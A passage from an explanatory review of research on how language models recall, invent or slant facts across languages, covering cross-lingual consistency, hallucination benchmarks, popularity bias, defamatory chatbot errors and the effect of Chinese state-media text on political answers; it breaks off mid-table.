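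The 90% figure is easy to overinterpret. It pools the eleven other languages, so different consistent errors in Korean and Hebrew could partly cancel out. A guess can also be close to the truth. A model that assumed Kreeda Bharti was a modern Indian organisation, and knew nothing else about it, might well give years that average around 1990. A model can also give the same wrong answer in two languages. The questions that ask for a year avoid some of these problems, because a program can check the answers exactly. On these questions, with ten answers combined, the difference in accuracy between source and other languages was no longer statistically significant for three of four models. But there are only about 70 such questions, so the test could easily miss a real difference.

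*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) used CLIKE, a set of general facts in 13 languages. With reasoning in the language of the question, accuracy was 62.1% for one attempt and 61.2% for a majority vote among 13 (another way of combining the 13 reached 64.0%). When the model chose which language to reason in, accuracy was 70.4% for one attempt and 75.0% for a vote among 13. For 76% of questions, at least one of the 13 attempts in the question's own language was right, so the right answer was often present but outvoted, as in the lower row of the table. Unlike ECLeKTic's facts, these have Wikipedia coverage in every language tested, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that scatter explains nearly everything.

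In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) also sampled answers repeatedly, including to questions with more than one valid answer, such as the nationality of someone with two citizenships. The mix of answers changed with the language of the question. Manev describes inconsistency as "at least partly a selection problem", in which the model has several answers available and the language influences which one it gives.

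Scatter in a model's answers complicates Goldman and colleagues' transfer score, the share of facts answered correctly in the source language that a model also gets right in another. If a model answered every question correctly half the time in every language, a test that takes one answer per question would give a transfer score of 50%, even though there was no gap between languages. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, therefore asked each question ten times and compared success rates. Between the small and large versions of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, the transfer score rose from 53.5% to 61%, but in both versions the success rate in other languages was about 82% of the rate in the source language. The larger model was more reliable in every language but no better at carrying facts between them. Part of the access gap measured by single-answer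 tests is therefore unreliability that would also appear if the questions were repeated in one language.

### Borrowing the original name

In another experiment, Piratla and colleagues changed only the names in target-language questions, replacing them with their source-language forms. For example, a Hebrew question about an entity from a Hindi article would contain the entity's name in Hindi. This change recovered 60 to 70% of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models had lost between the source and target languages, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

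The result suggests that names are the main source of error, at least for those models. It is also compatible with scattered answers, because an unfamiliar spelling could leave a model with several candidate entities. In other cases the model settles on one wrong entity, as Llama-3-70B did when it mistook Dijon for Rio de Janeiro in Hindi.

In six languages with different scripts, Piratla and colleagues found hardly any relationship between how many languages mention an entity on the web and how well models answer questions about it. If unfamiliar names were the only cause of missed facts, models should do better on entities mentioned in more languages. One ECLeKTic question, about which part of a goddess's body fell at Pavagadh, got a correct answer in almost every language, although the name Pavagadh appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean. Models can evidently recognise some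 names in spellings they have never seen, perhaps because they can work out the sound. Piratla and colleagues leave open why other names are harder.

Differences in script partly explain why models miss facts they know in another language. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, analysed five models that reason at length before answering. After allowing for how well each model reads each language, they found that accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the question used the same script as the fact's source language. Whether the two languages belonged to the same family made no significant difference.

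They also repeated the name test in a different form, placing the source-language name at the start of the model's reasoning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 points otherwise. For the three models tested, this closed between 13% and 38% of the gap between cross-script and same-script questions, much less than the 60 to 70% for Gemini 2.0. The two experiments used different models, measured the gap differently and put the name in different places. A model that reasons in English has also probably already tried to translate the name. For these reasons, the 60 to 70% figure can't be assumed to hold for newer models.

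In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) tested name recognition separately from factual recall. They asked the small model Qwen2.5-7B, in Marathi, whether two names, such as a stage name and a birth name, belonged to the same person. The model correctly identified 35.1% of true pairs in Latin script and 8.5% in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi and Hindi. It correctly rejected nearly all false pairs in both scripts.

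However, the model's internal scores ranked most true pairs above false ones. Adding a constant to the score for "yes" raised accuracy on Devanagari names, averaged over true and false pairs, from 52.5% to 87.9%. So the model had much of the information it needed but answered "no" too often. Asking again would not correct this bias, though it was found in a yes-or-no task and other models had different biases. Gemma-2-2b, for example, accepted most of the true pairs and most of the false ones.

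Gopal and colleagues also converted the Devanagari names into Latin letters automatically. This brought no reliable improvement, but the customary Latin spellings did help. The automatic spelling matched the customary one for fewer than 5% of names. For someone like Rashed Al Shashai, the English spelling the user types may matter a good deal.

### Where inconsistent facts sit in the network

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small sub-networks, the "experts", and a router sends each fragment of text to only a few of them. Many of the largest models now work this way. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, studied two of them, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and first counted how often their answers differed by language:

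| Questions | Languages | Model | Right in all languages | Right in some | Wrong in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 383 from ECLeKTic | 12 | GLM | 9 | 202 | 172 |
| | | Qwen | 6 | 156 | 221 |
| 250 on local knowledge | 31 | GLM | 0 | 158 | 92 |
| | | Qwen | 0 | 139 | 111 |
| 150 on prehistory | 42 | GLM | 0 | 122 | 28 |
| | | Qwen | 0 | 124 | 26 |

The models recalled almost no fact in every language. However, the researchers chose hard questions, and the number of languages exaggerates the effect. A model with an independent 95% chance of success in each of 42 languages would get all of them right only about 12% of the time. As the last column shows, the models did not recall between 45% and 58% of the ECLeKTic facts in any of the 12 languages, which is consistent with a coverage gap.

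For each fact that the model got right in some languages and wrong in others, the researchers compared the experts the router had used in the two groups of languages. They excluded the first and last layers and any expert that was active on many questions, and kept at most 25 experts per fact. Then they switched those experts off and asked the questions again. In GLM, switching off about 20 of 5,760 experts made 48% of the previously correct answers wrong. Switching off the same number of random experts made 5% wrong, and switching off the experts for a different question made 7% wrong. The effect was smaller in Qwen, at 36%, compared with 4% and 7% for the same two controls.

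These experts were spread fairly evenly through the layers, and most of them mattered for only one question. For 69 of 381 questions, switching them off left GLM without a correct answer in any language, so several languages rely on some of the same experts. That fits both the name explanation and scatter, since both assume that languages share a fact. It can't decide between them, because the method looks for experts common to the languages where the model succeeded and leaves out the outer layers, where names would mostly be converted. Forcing the model to use the identified experts in the languages where it had failed did not help. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the experts were missing something they needed from earlier layers, as would happen if the model had not recognised the name.

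### Which remedy fits which cause

If the model fails to recognise a name, translating the question or adding the name in English or the original language gives it a form it does recognise. If its answers vary around the right one, developers can collect several and keep the most common, or train the model to answer more consistently. If it keeps favouring a wrong answer, choosing the most common answer reinforces the mistake, so developers have to change that preference, for instance with prompts or by steering the model's internal activity.

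The cause of an error also affects how easily someone could exploit it. Buying a web address that a chatbot has invented for a small bank helps an attacker only if the chatbot keeps giving the same address. That is more likely when the chatbot misreads the bank's name in the same way each time than when its answers vary. This is an inference, as none of these experiments tested web addresses, but if it holds, consistent errors may matter more for manipulation than their share of the gap suggests.

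None of these remedies helps when a model never learned the fact. A familiar spelling would only help it recognise the entity. Asking ten times would produce ten guesses, and the most common guess might look well supported merely because it came up often. Liu and colleagues exclude facts that the model lacks altogether, and Piratla and colleagues caution that their analysis may hold only for languages that are well represented in training.

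For many questions, the larger problem is that the model gets the answer wrong even in the source language. If GPT-5 did as well on ECLeKTic in every language as it does in the source language, its accuracy in the other languages would rise by 6 points, but it would still get 35% of the questions wrong. Bajpai and colleagues found that across 20 models, accuracy in other languages rose almost linearly with accuracy in the source language, so a model that learns more facts in any language will usually answer more questions in the others too.

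## What models say when they lack the fact: inventing, substituting or declining

A model that lacks many facts does not necessarily tell its users more falsehoods, because it can decline to answer. Suppose that it answers correctly whenever it has the fact and that all its guesses are wrong. Then:

false answers = share of facts missing × share of those questions answered anyway

Two invented models show how the one that knows less can mislead fewer people:

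| Model | Facts missing | Answers anyway | False answers ÷ all questions | False answers ÷ questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 8% | 8.2% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 6% | 7.9% |

Model B declines 24% of all questions and Model A only 2%, so B's lower error rate comes with many missing answers. The last column excludes declined questions, and by that measure the two models are nearly equal. Published hallucination rates use either all questions or only answered questions as the denominator, and some count fragments of text instead of answers.

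Judged by accuracy alone, A would rank far above B, so researchers have to measure directly whether models invent answers more often when asked in Sindhi or Icelandic than in English.

### Hallucination rates by language

*Multi-FAct* (2024), an early test of model-written biographies, found that answers in English contained more facts and were more accurate than those in other languages. Later studies disagree about whether a shortage of text in a language makes models hallucinate more.

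Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, tested 11 open-weight models from six families, each with 2 to 9 billion parameters, in 30 languages. They drew articles at random from each language's Wikipedia, had GPT-4 write two questions about each article, and collected long answers to 51,133 questions. Checking the answers by hand would have cost too much, so they trained a detector that compares each answer with the Wikipedia article and flags the fragments that look false or unsupported.

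Because the detector makes mistakes, they corrected its counts:

hallucination rate = (P × fragments flagged) ÷ (R × all fragments)

Here P is the share of flagged fragments that are hallucinated, and R is the share of hallucinated fragments that the detector flags. If the detector flags 100 of 1,000 fragments, with P at 60% and R at 75%, then about 60 of the flags are correct. Those 60 are 75% of all the hallucinated fragments, so the total is about 80 and the hallucination rate is about 8%.

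Each model's average rate was between 7% and 12%. Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has about 18,000 articles, had the lowest rate, at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%. Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia.

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found a clear link. Their test, MultiWikiQHalluA, gives a model a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appears word for word in the passage. A detector then looks for anything in the model's answer that the passage does not support. These are the shares of answers with at least one flagged fragment:

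| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The studies differ most in their tasks. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues had models answer from memory, while Thoresen and Smart gave them a text that contained the answer. A wrong answer in the second test therefore can't come from a gap in the model's knowledge. It shows trouble with Icelandic itself, which matters for chatbots that retrieve documents, but it doesn't show that models invent more about Iceland or in Icelandic when they have no text to read.

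The detectors may also have widened the difference between the two studies' results. For 25 of the 30 languages, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues estimated P and R on errors that GPT-4 had inserted on purpose. Human annotators in the other five languages judged about 47% of these errors unlikely to fool a reader, so many were probably easier to spot than natural ones. The rates based on GPT-4's labels agreed well with those based on human labels (a correlation of 0.83), but this comparison covered only Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. These are all well resourced, so it is weak evidence about Sindhi. If the detector misses more natural errors in Sindhi than its performance on the inserted ones suggests, Sindhi's low rate is partly an artefact. Thoresen and Smart did not correct for their detector's errors, and they warn that it may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages,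 which would make the rates for those languages too high.

At the same hallucination rate, a longer answer contains more errors. If 8% of fragments are hallucinated, an answer of 300 fragments contains 24 hallucinated ones and an answer of 100 contains 8. The models tested by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues wrote longer answers in the languages they handled better. Thoresen and Smart's table counts an answer as faulty if it has a single flagged fragment, which penalises languages that the software cuts into smaller pieces. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of fragments at random, about 10% of ten-fragment answers would look faulty, compared with about 18% of twenty-fragment ones. This can explain only part of the Icelandic result, because the share of flagged fragments was also far higher in Icelandic (15% to 36%) than in English (1% to 3%).

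Model size affects how much models hallucinate but does not explain the disagreement. In the 30-language study, models with up to 3 billion parameters hallucinated more than those with 7 to 9 billion, especially if they supported many languages. In the Icelandic test, the two largest models made far fewer errors in every language than the smallest did, but they still erred at least six times as often in Icelandic as in English.

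Refusals could have lowered some of the rates in the 30-language study. If a model declines the questions it finds hardest in Sindhi, only the easier ones are counted. Vague answers have a similar effect, because they contain many words but few claims that could be false. The study's main results don't include refusal rates by language, so the size of this effect is unknown. The questions also came from different articles in each language, and the ones from the Sindhi Wikipedia may have been easier.

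There is fair evidence that small and medium-sized models misread Icelandic text more often than English text. There is no good evidence either way on whether they invent more from memory in low-resource languages. A better test would ask the same questions in every language and count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. It would also include the leading commercial models, which neither study tested.

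### Accepting false statements

When someone asks a chatbot whether a rumour is true, a model with a poor grasp of the subject can do harm by confirming a false claim, even if it invents nothing.

In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Korean and Japanese. They took 500 true statements from Wikidata and made four false versions of each by replacing one of its two entities, half the time with a plausible entity and half the time with a random one. For instance, "The capital of France is Paris" might become "The capital of France is Madrid" (plausible) or "The capital of France is the violin" (random). Five models then judged whether each statement was true or false.

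Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better in Korean than in German on the true statements, but much worse on the false ones. These are its results for plausible replacements of the statement's subject:

| | German | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts true statements | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Accepts false statements | 44.4% | 70.6% |
| Difference | 41.0 points | 17.8 points |

The last row matters because a model that answered "true" to everything would accept 100% of the true statements and be useless. In Korean, Llama answered "true" more often and was worse at telling true from false. A benchmark of only true statements would not have shown this. Mistral Nemo had a similar weakness in Japanese, where it rejected 53% to 55% of the plausible falsehoods, compared with 74% to 78% in the European languages.

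The other three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen3, showed no such gap, so it is not a general feature of Korean or Japanese. But Qwen3's even results are partly misleading, because its 14-billion-parameter version accepted only 22% of true statements in Korean. It rejected falsehoods there largely because it rejected most statements, true or false. Gemini had an advantage because it wrote the test sentences in all eight languages. Llama 3.1 does not officially support Korean or Japanese, although people use it in both.

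Surprisingly, the models were at least as good at rejecting plausible falsehoods as random ones in 59 of 80 comparisons. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that models judge claims by how familiar the combination of names is, and that absurd combinations give them no clear signal. If so, a model's rejection of a claim is weak evidence that it checked the claim against anything it learned.

### Do models fall back on famous names?

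When models lack the right answer, they often substitute a more famous one, but not consistently enough to make the substitution easy to predict. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on it. Depending on the topic, roughly 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers named an entity more popular than the right one.

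That range is less striking than it sounds. If wrong answers were typically as popular as right ones, about half of them would be the more popular of the two by chance. The median number of language editions, for the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, gives a clearer picture:

| Question | Right answer | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 21 | 5 |
| Performer of a song | 31.5 | 39 |
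| Birthplace of a player | 75 | 186 |

For films, the wrong directors were typically much more obscure than the right ones. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured famous wrong answers only for birthplaces, the topic on which it had the least knowledge. Only 13% of its wrong birthplaces were distinct, because it repeatedly named the same well-known cities. Guessing big cities is reasonable, since many players do come from them.

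Ni and colleagues also found that the model tended to give a wrong answer more probability when more Wikipedia articles mentioned both that answer and the subject (correlations of 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs). A film's producer, for example, appears in many of the same articles as the film, so a model may name the producer as the director with high confidence.

A more controlled test comes from Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. Their benchmark, PopMCQ, keeps each question and its right answer fixed and changes only how popular the three wrong options are, measured by Wikipedia page views. They tested 22 open-weight models and several commercial ones. In the "trap" version, all three wrong options are more popular than the right answer, and in the "reverse" version all three are less popular. Accuracy on one set of 874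 questions was as follows:

| Model | Random wrong options | Trap | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Famous wrong options lowered the scores of Claude and Gemini by 6 to 7 points but did not lower those of the four small models. Abdallah and colleagues nevertheless report a strong bias in the small models, because choosing a popular option in the trap version correlates very closely with being wrong. But every wrong option in that version is more popular than the right one, so the design guarantees the correlation.

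Fame did affect which wrong option a model chose. DeepSeek-V2-Lite picked one of the two most popular options 66% of the time in the trap version, where blind guessing would give 50%. For the small models, fame seems to affect which wrong option they choose more than how often they are wrong. The exception is a version with one very famous wrong option and two moderately known ones, in which the four small models lost 3 to 6 points.

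Another version of PopMCQ, which tests declining, gave more worrying results. The right answer is "None of the above", and the wrong options are one very popular entity and two obscure ones. On average, models chose "None of the above" 11% of the time and the popular entity 34% of the time. The two obscure options must have shared the remaining 55%, or about 27% each, so fame gave the popular entity only a modest advantage. The main failure was choosing any name instead of "None of the above". Models differed widely, with Qwen2.5-7B choosing "None of the above" on 3% of one question set and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 69%. Choosing it also differs slightly from abstaining, because a model has to be confident enough to reject three names.

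In a test about scientists, fame even seemed to help. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, paired scientists with similar careers and wrote a description that fitted both, except for one fact that ruled one of them out. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 each had to choose between the two names, at a lower and a higher level of reasoning. Error rates over 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%.

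The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions. All eight model settings made fewer errors on these questions than on the rest, the opposite of what would be expected if models tended to pick the more famous scientist. Claude, at its lower reasoning setting, erred on 17% of these questions and 34% of the others. A plausible reason is that models have more information about famous scientists and can rule them out more easily.

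Missing knowledge does not explain many of the errors. When the researchers asked about the deciding facts separately, Claude at the lower setting got both right for 61% of the questions it had failed. When they put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, there were no errors in six of the eight settings. Hu and colleagues conclude that models follow associations between particular people and particular awards, institutions or fields, rather than fame itself. Their test offers only two names and no chance to decline, so it can't show which name a model would give without those options. All the scientists have Wikipedia pages, so they are better documented than most people a user might ask about.

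### Misleading associations and plain inventions

A frequent association can displace a rarer one. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The words "North Korea" occur with his name so often that they outweighed the word "singer". The researchers call this knowledge overshadowing.

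To study it under controlled conditions, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements in two groups. Statements in both groups shared most of their text but had different answers, and one group was 2 to 100 times as common as the other. They measured how often the common answer turned up where the rare one was correct, relative to how often the model got the common one right. Call this rate R:

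R = α × log(ratio of common to rare statements ÷ c)

Here α and c are constants. Because of the logarithm, going from 2:1 to 10:1 raises R by as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. R was also higher in larger models and when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the question, as with the single word "singer". Zhang and colleagues used meaningless strings of text for this experiment, so the exact law may not carry over to ordinary facts. The experiment does show that a model can produce falsehoods from training text that contains none.

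This helps to reconcile the studies of fame. Under overshadowing, whether a model gives a wrong answer depends on how often that answer occurs with the words of the question, so a famous name has an advantage only if it often occurs with those words. Overshadowing also suggests a risk for people and places outside the English-speaking world. If most English text about a country concerns its ruler or its wars, a model asked about the country's singers may answer with facts about the ruler or the wars.

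For the least-known subjects, though, a model has few associations that could lead to a wrong answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorted 12,293 answers from Llama-3-8B by whether they depended on the subject's name. The researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They counted an error as an association if the prediction changed more than it did on average for correct answers. An example is the answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he made his career. They counted other errors as unconnected to the subject, such as naming Portland as the birthplace of a Brenda Johnston about whom the model has no information.

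| Subject's popularity | Correct | Wrong by association | Wrong and unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Unconnected inventions made up 84% of all errors. The threshold probably inflates this figure, since many correct answers must also fall below the average for correct answers. But the contrast between the two rows is too large to come from the threshold alone.

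A famous answer can be unconnected to the subject, as Portland is. The basketball players' birthplaces are probably also examples of this, with the model naming a likely city because it has no information about the player. A substituted famous name can therefore be either a default guess, which would be much the same for any unknown player, or a false link to something the model does associate with the subject.

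Cheang and colleagues found that unconnected inventions are easier to guard against than errors by association. Existing detectors, which examine the model's internal activity, could usually tell unconnected inventions from correct answers, scoring 0.86 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For errors by association they scored only 0.48 to 0.69, and training the model to decline these also worked much less well. This is encouraging for the most obscure subjects, because a model may show signs that it is about to invent something, such as a small bank's web address. People and organisations with some presence in the training text are harder to protect.

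In August 2024, the German broadcaster SWR reported that Microsoft's Copilot had described Martin Bernklau, a journalist who had covered court cases around Tübingen for decades, as guilty of crimes he had reported on, including child abuse. His name very likely became linked to these crimes because his byline appears on articles about them. Copilot also searches the web, so the error may have come from the pages it found and not from training.

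In March 2025, the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened. The answer did correctly give his home town and the number and sex of his children. Noyb searched newspaper archives for a case that might explain the answer and found none, so the story looks more like an invention than a confusion with someone else's case. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had started to search the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story.

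Single cases like these prove that an error is possible and show how serious it can be. They also show details that a benchmark would miss, such as how including Holmen's real home town made the rest of the answer more believable. But they can't show how often such errors happen, because nobody knows how many people have looked themselves up and found nothing wrong. Victims of bizarre accusations are also more likely to complain than people whose employer a chatbot gets wrong. Neither case is evidence that the query language mattered, or that Germans and Norwegians face a higher risk than Americans. Testing that would require asking the same question about many comparable people, in several languages, with repeated attempts.

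### How language and culture steer the answer

*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) compares how models treat Arab and Western entities in Arabic and in English. Its benchmark, CAMeL-2, lists 58,086 entities in both languages, including places, personal names, dishes and sports clubs. It also has 367 passages, taken from Arabic social media posts and translated into English, where researchers can insert these names.

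One test uses passages that call for an Arab entity and measures how often a model gives a higher probability to a Western one, so the ideal score is 0%. For names and places, models did better in English, where scores fell to about 15% to 30%, than in Arabic, where scores were nearly always higher. For food and drink, models did badly in both languages.

In the other test, the model reads a passage and picks out the entity it mentions. Llama-3.3-70B scored as follows:

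| Type of entity | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Authors | 92.6% | 90.3% | 99.0% | 99.2% |

In Arabic, the gap between Arab and Western entities is large for places, women's names and clubs, but it nearly disappears in English. Food and authors show hardly any gap in either language. The test measures reading rather than recall, so it doesn't show that Llama has less knowledge of Arab places. But a model that doesn't detect a name in a question or search result can't look up the right facts about it.

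A shortage of text explains only some of this. Models did poorly on names that appear fewer than ten times in a large web archive, but they also did poorly in Arabic on names that appear more than a million times. Naous and Xu found that many of these are also ordinary words. The name of the dish *makloube* also means "flipped", and Arabic has no capital letters to mark a name. Even models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy on frequently mentioned Arab places whose names double as words, while most models reached nearly 90% on other Arab places. Western names spelled in Arabic letters rarely have a second meaning, so they are easier to recognize as names. Some Arab names are also common words in Persian or Urdu, which use the same script, and models did worse on these too.

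More Arabic training text therefore might not help. Models whose software stores a large number of Arabic words as single units did especially badly on names that are also ordinary words, probably because the model then receives the same unit for both. Asking the question in English avoids this problem.

The query language can also pull answers towards a country associated with that language. *FIBER* (Munis, Yılmaz and colleagues, 2025) tested small open-weight models in English, Italian and Turkish on topics such as official languages, company locations and World Heritage sites. The researchers ranked a fixed list of candidate answers by the probability the model gave each, rather than having the models write their own. For example, a model asked in Italian about Canada's official languages might rank Italian above French. The same pull may have helped models answer correctly about Al Shashai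 in Arabic, but it would produce a wrong answer about a Moroccan painter.

For each topic, Munis and colleagues listed the entities linked to Italy or Turkey and calculated what share of them appeared among the model's top answers. They left English out of this bias score because too many countries use it. The score exceeded 0.5 for 31% of the topics and was higher in Turkish than in Italian for 83%. That comparison is rough because the lists differ in length. For the locations of sites, the Turkish list had three names and the Italian one eight. A high rank also doesn't mean that the model would have given that answer if it had been free to write its own or to decline.

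## Experiments on which language's sources a model follows

The language of a political question may affect a model's answer because of who writes in that language. Much of the text in Chinese or Turkmen comes from countries where the government decides what newspapers print. Some researchers have traced government text into training data and measured its effect on answers. Others have given models documents in two languages and recorded which language's documents the answers followed.

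### Government text in the training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six linked studies, five of them about China, in *State media control influences large language models*. They call news "state-coordinated" if the Chinese government scripted or selected it. Their collection contains 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping.

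In the first study, researchers searched for text from state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, an open training set drawn from Common Crawl, with about 189 million Chinese documents. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles to make it likely that one had copied the other or that both had copied a third text. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

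The matches outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio is somewhat misleading because it compares copies anywhere on the web with the pages of a single site. When the researchers looked for copied Wikipedia text in a similar way, state-coordinated text was still 12 times as common. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would miss most of the matches.

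Counting by website gives a much lower figure for Chinese. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, another large web collection, for the websites of state media outlets. These sites supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages and 1.0% of the Russian ones. The share was far higher in several languages with less text online:

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from government-controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
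|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

"State media" here includes editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so the last column matters most. But since 2025, the database behind that column has classed the parent agency of Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, as controlled, so the Uyghur figure can't be read as the Chinese government's share.

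State media supplied only 0.19% of English pages by 2025. But controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump happened mainly because independent outlets blocked the crawlers that collect training text.

In their second study, Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models could recite state-coordinated text. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of such text, gave each model the first half of each phrase and checked whether the continuation came close to the original. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. This is good evidence that the models were trained on state-coordinated text, but weak evidence of how much, because official slogans recur in nearly identical form and are easy to memorise.

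The researchers repeated the test on models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Newer and larger models completed more of the phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, since the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without comment.

### What this text does to a model's answers

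Reading a text does not necessarily change what a model says about politics. To test this, the third study continued the training of Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. Waight and colleagues used three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same years
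- general web pages from CulturaX, without state-coordinated text

The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents of extra Chinese training, gave all the copies the same training in following English instructions, and asked each one 144 questions about China. GPT-4o then compared each answer with one from a model that had skipped the Chinese training, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the Chinese training had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the copy's answer about half the time. It chose the copy's answer in almost 80% of comparisons after only 6,400 documents of scripted news.

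All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, so some of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. Scripted news had the largest effect, even compared with state-controlled news on similar events. For example, when asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on general web pages both answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

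The 80% is a share of comparisons, so a slightly warmer answer counts as much as a complete reversal. The experiment also makes the model unusually easy to influence, because Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to offset the new articles and because the last text in training affects a model more. Commercial models are trained on such articles mixed in with a vast amount of other text. A repeat with Llama 3.1 addresses the choice of model but not the order of training. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's tone, but not how large the shift is in ChatGPT or Claude.

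Asking in another language gave only partial protection. Training on simplified Chinese also changed answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with it, and, less strongly, in Korean. It affected English answers too, though less than Chinese ones.

### The same question in Chinese and in English

If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same 70 questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and the political system in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language. Nine research assistants then chose the answer more favourable to China, without knowing which language the question had been asked in. On average, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language question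 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

With an AI judge and a larger set of questions, the share for China was 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Each company's larger model showed the larger difference, so greater capability did not remove it.

The fifth study used real questions from users, with 822 prompts from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the prompts mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and the study found the same pattern. In a separate sample of political conversations with ChatGPT in Chinese, half the users wanted help with writing, such as a school essay, and 30% wanted information or an opinion. When users get help with writing, the slant may reach readers who never used the chatbot.

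These comparisons can't say which answer is closer to the truth. An answer that is more favourable in Chinese is also less favourable in English, and the English one could be the slanted one. Chinese answers might also be more positive about everything. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, provide an independent check on that possibility. They asked four models to write letters, reports and other texts about 30 issues concerning China and 30 concerning the US, and had another model classify the stance of each text. Subtracting the share of unfavourable texts from the share of favourable ones gives the following, in percentage points:

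| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
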